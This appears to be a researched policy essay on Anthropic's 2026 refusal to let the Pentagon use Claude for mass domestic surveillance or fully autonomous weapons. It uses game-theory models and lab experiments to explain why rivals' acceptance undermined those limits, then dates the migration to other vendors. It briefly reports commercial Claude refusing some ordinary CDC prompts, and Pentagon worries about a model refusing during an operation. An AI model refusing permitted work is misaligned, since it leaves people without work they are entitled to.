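# Whether one AI developer's limits on government use survive when its rivals accept unrestricted terms

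## The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) clashed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI system. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to most of that but refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its main rivals, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, reached agreements with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic.

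The episode raises the general question of whether one supplier's limit on government use has any effect once the government can buy a similar product without it. The answer depends partly on the kind of limit.

### Where a use restriction sits

A use restriction is a limit that a developer sets, in a contract or usage policy, on what a customer may do with its model. A usage policy lists prohibited applications, and customers must agree to it to get access. The policy doesn't physically prevent them from breaking that agreement.

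Developers also build limits into the product by training a model to decline certain requests and running separate monitoring software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's later lawsuit, describes all of these protections in the commercial version of Claude.

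Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has looser limits than the commercial model, in both its training and its usage policy. Anthropic trained it to work with classified material that the commercial model may refuse. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's general policy, which bans designing weapons and tracking a person's location without consent, including in "battlefield management applications". An armed force could do little under those terms, but by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,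 as it always had.

The court called this policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, likewise says the company can influence a model's behavior only before the military deploys it. On a classified network (a closed government system for secret work), Anthropic cannot read prompts, alter or update the model, or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

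Fortune (2026) reported at the height of the dispute that the two restrictions also existed as safeguards inside Claude. This may be at least partly true, because a model keeps its trained behavior wherever it is deployed. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A trained refusal could in principle also occur on a classified network, but Anthropic could not add or trigger one after delivery.

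### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said the awards were meant to develop "agentic" workflows for a range of military missions. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

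Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, identifies Anthropic's award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, so they do not automatically include its standard clauses or dispute procedure. The limits on use are whatever the two sides negotiate.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Besides building prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics to "warfighting", all four developers agreed to brief officials on what their next models would be able to do, forecast the risks, and send engineers and policy staff to simulated exercises. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings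 on its operations. Later amendments expanded the work.

Anthropic gained its position on classified networks separately. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Claude Gov followed in March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions in place throughout.

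The Pentagon had contracts with four AI developers but relied on one, Anthropic, for classified work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, from February 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were used only in unclassified settings, with talks under way about classified ones. Reports differ slightly on whether Claude was the only model cleared for classified use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* cites reporting that it was the only frontier language model authorized for classified networks, while Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, describes it as "among the only" ones.

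### The January 2026 memo

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform intended to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" terms. Such terms, also worded as "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes", let an agency use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept two.

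On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy in an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). The memo is mostly about speed. In it, Hegseth orders officials to have new models in use within 30 days of public release and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. He also requires systems built from interchangeable parts, so that the Pentagon can replace a component at commercial speed without the main contractor's help. That would also make it easier to change AI vendors.

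The passage that mattered for Anthropic comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gives the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

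Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. Tillipman reads the memo as covering technical safeguards as well as contract clauses, since a model that refuses a lawful request constrains the military just as a clause does. The memo's wording seems to support that reading, because "models free from" constraints covers more than contracts. The memo does not define "lawful", so in practice the department's own officials interpret the law first.

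Tillipman also treats the memo as the origin of the conflict. In the court's chronology, the demand came a few months earlier, so the memo probably turned an existing negotiating position into a rule. After January 9, any official who gave Anthropic an exception would have departed from the secretary's written order.

### What the two limits covered

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave the fullest public wording of the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated February 26. They are "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The court papers call the same two limits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

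Both limits were narrow. The surveillance limit protected Americans but did not restrict foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The weapons limit allowed partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and it did not restrict intelligence analysis, operational planning or cyber operations. It also did not cover systems in which Claude proposes targets and a person approves each strike. Anthropic said that every draft it had offered would have let the military use Claude for missile defense.

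The two limits are narrow but not entirely clear. A senior official complained to Axios that there was a considerable gray area around both categories, and said it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with a vendor. The complaint has some merit, because "mass" has no obvious threshold, and a human can be "in the loop" but have very little control if the machine presents targets faster than anyone can assess them.

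### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's lead negotiator, argued first that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and the military complies. In his view, a company that adds its own rules is making policy without being elected to do so. "That is not democratic," he told reporters in February. He said that surveillance law had already been through the democratic process, and that the department had long had regulations on autonomy in weapons. He did not object to safeguards as such, but DefenseScoop reported that he wanted them "tuned for our use cases — so long as they're lawful".

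His other argument was that a vendor must not be able to stop a mission. He gave the example of a hypersonic missile launched from China, which he said leaves 90 seconds to respond. That scenario had already strained the talks. In December 2025, Albergotti reports, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would keep Claude from helping to stop such an attack. People familiar with the administration say that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic in the moment. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false". Michael repeated his version in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call in real time for an exception.

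The two accounts are closer than they sound. Anthropic had suggested that it might waive its limits in particular circumstances, which implies that someone would have to ask for a waiver. An exemption written in advance removes that problem for missile defense, but not for cases nobody foresaw. An unnamed Pentagon official raised this objection with Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

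After the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it, according to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations beyond routine technical matters. Michael took the inquiry as a warning. In an interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), he recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next such fight, and realizing that the Pentagon had no alternative supplier.

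The undisputed facts about access rule out the strong version of this argument, in which Anthropic switches Claude off in mid-operation. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which the model might refuse something because of its training and testing before deployment might not catch it. But deleting two clauses from a contract would not change the model's training. Dependence on a single vendor is also a reason to bring in a second one, whatever the first one's terms are. Michael made the same point when he told the same interviewers that he wanted all the developers, on identical terms, because he needed redundancy.

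### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that legality is the wrong test for domestic surveillance because the law was written before the technology existed. Amodei gave the example of commercial data, since current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them all. A capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and so break privacy law by accident.

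Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that current models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets alone, and that the oversight such weapons would need does not exist yet. He did not oppose the weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. In a January email to Michael, he said the limits were based on a manufacturer's knowledge of how its models fail, and denied second-guessing the military's expertise.

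The objection to autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as models become more reliable. Greater reliability would make surveillance more effective, so the objection to it would remain unless Congress or the courts changed what is lawful.

The disagreement was also most concrete over purchased data. The Pentagon said that it would obey the law and that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons". If so, the two clauses would have restricted it little. But a promise to obey the law does not protect against a practice that is already legal, and Anthropic's clause was meant for precisely that case. Michael replied that Congress, not a software company, should close such gaps. That is a serious argument, but it does not explain why a company should have to sell its product for such a practice in the meantime, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy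 elsewhere.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from covered defense work. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to the country and the other as essential to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either limit. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused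 and offered to help move the military to another provider. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

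## Why a rival's acceptance weakens a refusal

Anthropic could keep Claude out of the two uses it objected to by refusing, but whether the Pentagon could still use AI for them depended on what else it could buy. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026), another company is likely to step in even if one refuses on safety grounds. That is usually right, but a lone refusal can hold under some conditions, and simple arithmetic can identify them.

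### When a buyer switches

An agency that dislikes a vendor's use restriction can put up with it or replace the vendor. Call the cost of the restriction to the agency r. Replacing the vendor has two costs of its own. One is the capability lead, g, which is how much better the vendor's model serves the agency than the best model available without the restriction. The other is the switching cost, s, meaning the time, money and lost performance of the change itself. The agency does better to stay only while

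r < g + s.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 20, g is 12 and s is 15. The agency would lose 27 by leaving and 20 by staying, so it stays, though it complains. Then a rival releases a better model, which cuts g to 3, and gets it running on the agency's networks, which cuts s to 5. The restriction and the agency's dislike of it haven't changed, so the agency would still lose 20 by staying, but it would now lose only 8 by leaving, so it leaves.

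Suppose the rival adopts the same limits. Its model is still nearly as good, but switching to it no longer removes the restriction. The agency has to measure g against the next model down, which is much weaker, so g rises to 25. Leaving costs 30, so the agency stays. It might still switch between the two restricted vendors over price, but the limits would survive.

Claude's position in 2025 was probably closest to the first case, because it had few if any rivals on classified networks and a new one could expect vetting to take as long as Anthropic's had, unless the Pentagon chose to speed it up.

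The switching cost gives less protection than the formula suggests, because the agency incurs s once but r and g every year. If r and g in the first set of numbers are annual, an agency planning one year ahead stays, because r is 20 and g plus s is 27. Over two years, r comes to 40 and g plus s comes to 24 + 15 = 39, so it leaves. The buyer can also lower s directly. In his January memo, Hegseth demanded interchangeable parts, which would lower s for every AI vendor at once.

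It is harder to say what belongs in r. If we take the Pentagon at its word, it lost few uses to the two limits. Its behavior makes more sense if r also includes the precedent of letting a vendor set terms and the risk of a refusal in an emergency. A limit with an r close to zero survives even when the buyer has a perfect substitute, but only because it forbids almost nothing the buyer wants to do.

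The formula also assumes that the buyer must choose one vendor. A buyer with two can keep the restricted model for permitted work and use the other for the rest. The limit then doesn't prevent any use, and the restricted vendor loses only part of its business. The Pentagon could have done this with Claude. It banned Anthropic instead, which suggests that it wanted more than the two uses. This fits Michael's remark that he wanted every developer on identical terms.

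### Who has to join a common line

With r at 20 and s at 5, the agency will leave for any unrestricted model that is less than 15 behind. A common line therefore has to include every developer within that distance, but developers further back don't need to join. Suppose three rival models trail the leader by 3, 9 and 25. If only the nearest rival joins, g is 9, and the agency leaves because g plus s is 14, which is less than r. If the second joins too, the agency stays even if the third doesn't join, because g is then 25.

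Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published days before the Pentagon's deadline, urged Google and OpenAI to refuse alongside Anthropic. It argued that the scarcity of frontier models gives their developers leverage over the buyer only if they use it together. But xAI had reportedly just agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified settings without restrictions. A joint refusal by the other three could therefore work only if Grok was too far behind to replace Claude by itself.

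Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, limit what any such line can achieve. A license may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot take back copies, see how people use them, or refuse a buyer. If the best open-weight model is 10 behind the leader, g can never exceed 10, even if every company signs the same pledge. If s is 5, any restriction whose burden on the buyer exceeds 15 will fail.

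The cap depends on the best open-weight model the buyer is willing to run, so security doubts about a model's origin would raise it. It also varies with the task. Combining purchased location records may not need the strongest model, so g may be small for the use the seller wants to prevent.

### The sellers' choice

If a common line would protect the limits, the developers still have to want to hold it. Take two sellers who have both pledged to keep the same limits, and a buyer who offers a contract worth 10 to whoever drops them. If both sellers act alike, they share the contract and get 5 each. Each also values the survival of the limits at 4, and they survive only if both hold. A seller that accepts the buyer's terms pays k for breaking its pledge, in lost staff, customers, reputation or self-respect. A seller that refuses alone gets no contract and suffers a penalty, p. The payoffs to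 one seller, again illustrative, are:

| | Rival holds | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds** | 9 | −p |
| **Seller accepts** | 10 − k | 5 − k |

If k is below 1, accepting pays more whatever the rival does. With k at 0, a seller that accepts gets 10 instead of 9 if its rival holds, and 5 instead of −p if its rival accepts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sellers accept and get 5 each, although both would have got 9 by holding. Trust doesn't help, because a seller that is certain its rival will hold still earns more by accepting.

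When k is between 1 and 5 + p, a seller's best choice depends on its rival. For example, suppose k and p are both 3. If the rival holds, holding gives 9 and accepting gives 7. If the rival accepts, holding gives −3 and accepting gives 2. Each seller does best by matching the other, so both holding and both accepting are stable outcomes. Which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to hold.

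If a seller gives its rival a probability q of holding, it expects 9q − p(1 − q) from holding and 5 + 5q − k from accepting. Holding is better when q is above (5 + p − k)/(4 + p). With k and p at 3, that threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. If the buyer raises p to 10, the threshold rises to 12/14, or about 86%. Both sellers would still get 9 from holding together and would still prefer that outcome, but holding alone now carries a larger penalty. A supply-chain-risk designation is a penalty of this kind, and every other developer can see it.

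If k is above 5 + p, holding is the seller's best choice whatever the rival does. The seller then refuses even when it expects to lose the contract and be punished. But the threshold rises with p, so a buyer that can punish severely enough can raise it above almost any seller's k.

Clear public pledges raise k. Just Security warned that if developers gave up their commitments for one powerful customer, people would see those commitments as marketing and stop believing later promises about safety. A vague pledge is easier to break because the seller can claim to have kept it. Axios reported that OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

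The model's sellers choose at the same moment, but in February 2026 the real ones could watch each other. If k is above 1, a seller that sees its only rival refuse should refuse too, since 9 is more than 10 − k. A public first refusal should then be enough to preserve the limits. OpenAI signed after Anthropic had refused in public, perhaps because its k was low or because it believed that its own agreement preserved the limits. The model also leaves out a third seller, xAI. Once xAI had accepted, OpenAI could reasonably think that the limits would not survive even if it refused. In that case its choice was between 5 − k and −p.

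Having more rivals makes it harder for a seller to refuse unrestricted terms, even if none of them has accepted yet. Suppose a seller will refuse only if it is at least 71% confident that all its rivals will too. If it has one rival, which it thinks is 80% likely to refuse, it refuses. With three rivals, each independently 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the payoffs are unchanged, so is the 71% threshold, and the seller accepts. Four developers had Pentagon awards in 2025, so each had three rivals.

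Sellers also differ in how much the government can hurt them. A company that sells the government other products, or needs its permits, has a higher p than one that sells it only a model. The government can start with the seller that is easiest to pressure, then use that seller's acceptance to discourage the others from refusing.

### Cooperation among developers

The general form of this problem was familiar in AI policy well before the dispute. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines whether competition would lead companies to spend too little on making their systems safe. It calls this a collective-action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes that it should defect. Older definitions required defection to be the better choice regardless of what others do. The paper requires only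 that it be the better choice given what each expects of the others, so its definition covers the trust problem in the middle range of k as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

They use the same kind of two-company table, with letters for the payoffs, and derive five factors that favor cooperation. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a high q in the sellers' game), gain a lot from cooperating together (a value above 9 for holding together), and lose little when a rival fails to reciprocate (a small p). They are also more likely to cooperate if exploiting a cooperative rival brings little gain (a low 10 − k) and mutual defection is bad for everyone (a low 5 − k). The Pentagon's threats increased the loss from refusing when a rival accepts, and its offer of the whole contract to whoever accepted increased the gain from exploiting a rival's refusal.

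Askell and colleagues argue that close competitors find cooperation harder, because each has more to gain by exploiting the other's restraint. A close rival also reduces g in the buyer's calculation. A developer with close rivals therefore has less leverage over its customer and can rely less on those rivals to cooperate.

Repeated dealing helps, in their account, because companies can build trust early and have reason to fear retaliation. Even in the prisoner's dilemma with k at 0, a series of contracts can make holding the better choice. A seller that undercuts its rival gains 1 on the first contract. If the rival responds by accepting every time from then on, the seller loses 4 on each later one. Holding is therefore better if each contract matters at least a fifth as much as the one before it. But this assumes that later contracts will be similar in size and their terms still open. The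 Pentagon's plan for one standard clause in every AI contract turned much of a long series into one decision.

Their analysis applies only in part to military contracts. Writing in 2019 about safety in general, they listed three outside forces that discourage companies from cutting corners: customers who pay more for safe products, liability for harm, and regulation. In a Pentagon contract, the customer is paying to have the limits removed and is part of the government that writes the regulations. Competition between sellers can also benefit the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a collective-action problem for the companies but benefits their customers. The Pentagon could likewise see the companies' failure to hold a common line as competition removing a condition that no vendor had the right to impose. Whether that view is right depends on the merits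 of the two limits, which the game takes as given.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own development of AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. According to Axios, the company revised its safety policy around the time of the dispute and now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's restraint on pauses therefore depends on its rivals, although on the two limits it acted like a seller with k above 5 + p.

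### "If I don't, someone else will"

In the sellers' game k is fixed, but a rival's acceptance may also lower it. An executive who expects another company to do the work anyway may feel less guilty about taking the contract. Economists call this the replacement excuse, and it is familiar to arms sellers. As British foreign secretary in 2016, Boris Johnson used it when he told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily supply them.

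Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse on 252 people, mostly students. In one version, each person decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or refuse and let it live. In the other, people chose simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one took the money, eight mice died. A group member's choice was therefore "pivotal", meaning it changed the outcome, only if the other seven all refused. When deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In groups, 58.6% did, even though eight mice were at stake, and every group lost its mice. The people who thought they were least likely to be pivotal were the most willing to take the money.

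The difference in that experiment was only just statistically significant, but Falk and colleagues found a larger one when they replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% of participants kept €10 instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3% did. When they repeated the experiment, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among people deciding alone.

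In a third version, participants chose in turn and knew what the others had done, which is closer to what happened among the AI developers. Of those who chose first, 43.3% took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. But of the 153 people who chose after someone had destroyed the donation, only eight, or 5.2%, turned the money down. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation.

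Group size mattered too. From the mouse data, Falk and colleagues estimated that groups of eight would eventually settle at one outcome, in which nearly everyone who weighs consequences takes the money. Groups of three could settle at any of three outcomes, with 14.0%, 65.6% or 85.5% choosing to kill. A handful of AI developers is closer to the small group, where expectations can affect which outcome results.

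These experiments were designed so that one selfish choice was enough. In a market, whether a seller who refuses can be replaced depends on how much the other sellers can supply. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman varied this capacity in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024). Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. In two versions, every trader had a quota of one unit or three, so anyone who abstained reduced the total harm. In a third, any trader could serve the entire market. Some trades brought the two parties only a few cents. The share of participants who tried to make such trades was 16% under the one-unit quota, 32% under the three-unit quota and 83% without quotas. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so those who traded were mostly breaking a norm they still held.

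Once other developers' models were running on classified networks, the Pentagon was in something like the market without quotas, because a software company with enough computing power can serve an additional customer far more easily than a factory can. Before then, Anthropic was more like a trader with a quota that nobody else could fill.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging for a common line. In a series of experiments, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found signs that a clear social norm can limit the effect of the excuse. The 2017 working paper of the same title stated the result more firmly, reporting that people did not use the excuse at all if a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but did use it if no norm existed. The later, more cautious wording seems the safer guide, especially since Ziegler and colleagues found that people broke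 a norm they accepted.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to resolve the conflict with a survey experiment on 2,414 people in Germany. Participants faced choices such as a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey with lower emissions, and some were told that someone else might take the seat if they didn't. In preliminary results, that sentence alone led to more selfish choices and raised people's estimates of how selfishly others would behave. The excuse could be damaging in the sellers' game because it would lower q as well as k.

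Findings in this field are sometimes revised. A study by Falk and Szech seemed to show that markets erode morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later reproduced its main effect but attributed it to repeated play rather than the market. Ziegler and colleagues controlled for repetition and still found some erosion.

The evidence on firms is much weaker. Participants in the laboratory decided privately over small sums, and in the mouse experiment Falk and colleagues paid them in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what they had earned. A developer decides in public, after making promises, with employees and customers watching, and it can hope to influence its rivals by going first. This should make it more willing to keep refusing than an anonymous student. But it also has investors and far larger sums at stake, and it may face punishment for refusing, which nobody in these experiments did.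 The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely a company is to accept. The finding more likely to apply to companies is that people give in far more readily once they believe the harm will happen even if they refuse.

Even the protection that Bartling and Özdemir found depends on a norm that people recognize, and here people disputed the norm. An executive who agreed with Michael that such limits are undemocratic needed no excuse to accept unrestricted terms.

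## How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. At the time, only one of Anthropic's rivals was known to have agreed to do classified work, and that deal had become public four days earlier. The Pentagon gave up its supplier before it had a proven substitute. The replacement took about seven months, a month longer than the president had allowed.

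### The agreements

xAI agreed first. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, it told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. OpenAI and Google had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified systems, but that concession was small. As one person familiar with the talks pointed out, staff on those systems want to finish their slides faster and aren't developing autonomous weapons.

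On February 23, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Google was "close" to a deal and OpenAI was "not close", but the official disputed that Google was much further along. The Pentagon had just gone back to OpenAI with what one source called "a new sense of urgency".

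OpenAI signed within four days. On the morning of February 27 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still saying that he shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Late that evening he announced an agreement for classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that he said it reflected the same principles. Google took two months longer. The Information reported Google's classified deal on April 28, in a story Reuters summarized in the Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

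On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight as suppliers for Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

Not all eight suppliers could substitute for Claude. On CNBC that day, Michael sorted them into open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, the three rivals that had held Pentagon awards since July 2025, developed leading proprietary models. The open-source providers were probably NVIDIA and Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Michael called the open-source effort new for the department. It may matter more in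 the long run, because a model that the Pentagon can run itself limits the lead of any vendor that restricts how its models are used.

### From signature to working system

When the Pentagon announced the eight companies, some were already on contract and others were still settling details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The outlet's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no availability dates for the models and no payment figures. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had still released "no meaningful information" about the contracts' safeguards.

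As of June 8, fifteen weeks after xAI's agreement became public, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The replacement is easiest to date on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, almost nine months later. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The dispute had ended the plan to add Claude.

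Nine months is a long time for unclassified work, which is the easier setting, but the classified work could still take less. The Pentagon probably sent its engineers to its secret networks first, because it already had Gemini on GenAI.mil and had no such fallback on those networks. Anthropic's position also depended little on unclassified work, since 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil without Claude by May.

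On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the military's classified systems had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The article also quotes him on what users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting and analyzing military intelligence, thought of ChatGPT and Grok. Claude had reached classified networks mainly through Maven. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

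Counted from the president's order, the sequence was:

| Date (2026) | Days after the order | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | −4 | Official confirms xAI's classified agreement | Signed |
| February 27 | 0 | OpenAI announces its agreement | Signed |
| April 28 | 60 | Press reports Google's agreement | Signed |
| May 1 | 63 | Pentagon announces eight companies | Partly signed |
| June 8 | 101 | Press reports tests of three rivals' models | Testing |
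| August 31 | 185 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | Working, unclassified |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90% has moved | Working, classified |
| October 5 | 220 | BBC reports the end of Anthropic's use | Complete |

### When Claude left Maven

Accounts conflict on when Claude was removed from the Pentagon's systems. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources put Claude's removal from Maven in late September. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) stated on May 3 that Palantir had already pulled Claude from the department's platforms.

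The earliest date has the weakest support because WinBuzzer gives it in a single line and the Pentagon was still testing replacements five weeks later. That leaves Michael's account and the BBC's. Michael ran the migration and should know when it happened, but he had a reason to make it look quick, since he had argued that the military could do without Anthropic.

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right. The military may have moved its analysts to other models by early summer but removed the last pieces of Claude only in September, because a large system can call a model in many places and some are easy to overlook until someone tries to switch the model off. If so, Michael was describing when people stopped relying on Claude rather than when the software was gone, which is the date the BBC's sources gave. His date matters more for judging how hard it was to switch, because by then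 the Pentagon could have managed without Anthropic. On the evidence so far, that was between two and seven months after the order, probably nearer the middle.

### What the change cost

Before the break, officials admitted that Claude would be hard to replace. One told Axios that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications, and that any break would need "an orderly replacement". Another said the process would be massively disruptive. These admissions deserve some weight because they weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position while it was threatening to drop Anthropic.

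Legal Insurrection's *Trump Orders Government-Wide Break With Anthropic in High-Stakes AI Defense Clash* reproduces the president's order, which told all agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave those "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. That period, a rough official estimate of the time required, ended in late August. On August 26, BFM.ru, a Russian business news service, reported in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by late September.

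Michael gave the same 90% figure two weeks later. Perhaps very little changed in between, or perhaps the figure was always approximate. He also didn't specify what he was counting, and 90% of systems could be much more or much less than 90% of the work. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's report.

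The phase-out also let the military keep using Claude during a war, although the Pentagon had just called Anthropic a security risk. The United States attacked Iran on February 28, the day after the president's order. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven supported strikes there over 38 days. An immediate cutoff would have removed Claude from Maven during the system's busiest weeks, when no rival was ready to take over.

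Anthropic's conduct made this easier. Amodei had offered to help with a handover, and the company could not shut off the copies already on classified networks. Anthropic refused the new terms but let the Pentagon keep the old product for half a year, which made leaving fairly safe. Switching would have been much harder if the refusal had taken effect at once, but an immediate cutoff during a war would have confirmed Michael's warning about vendors stopping missions.

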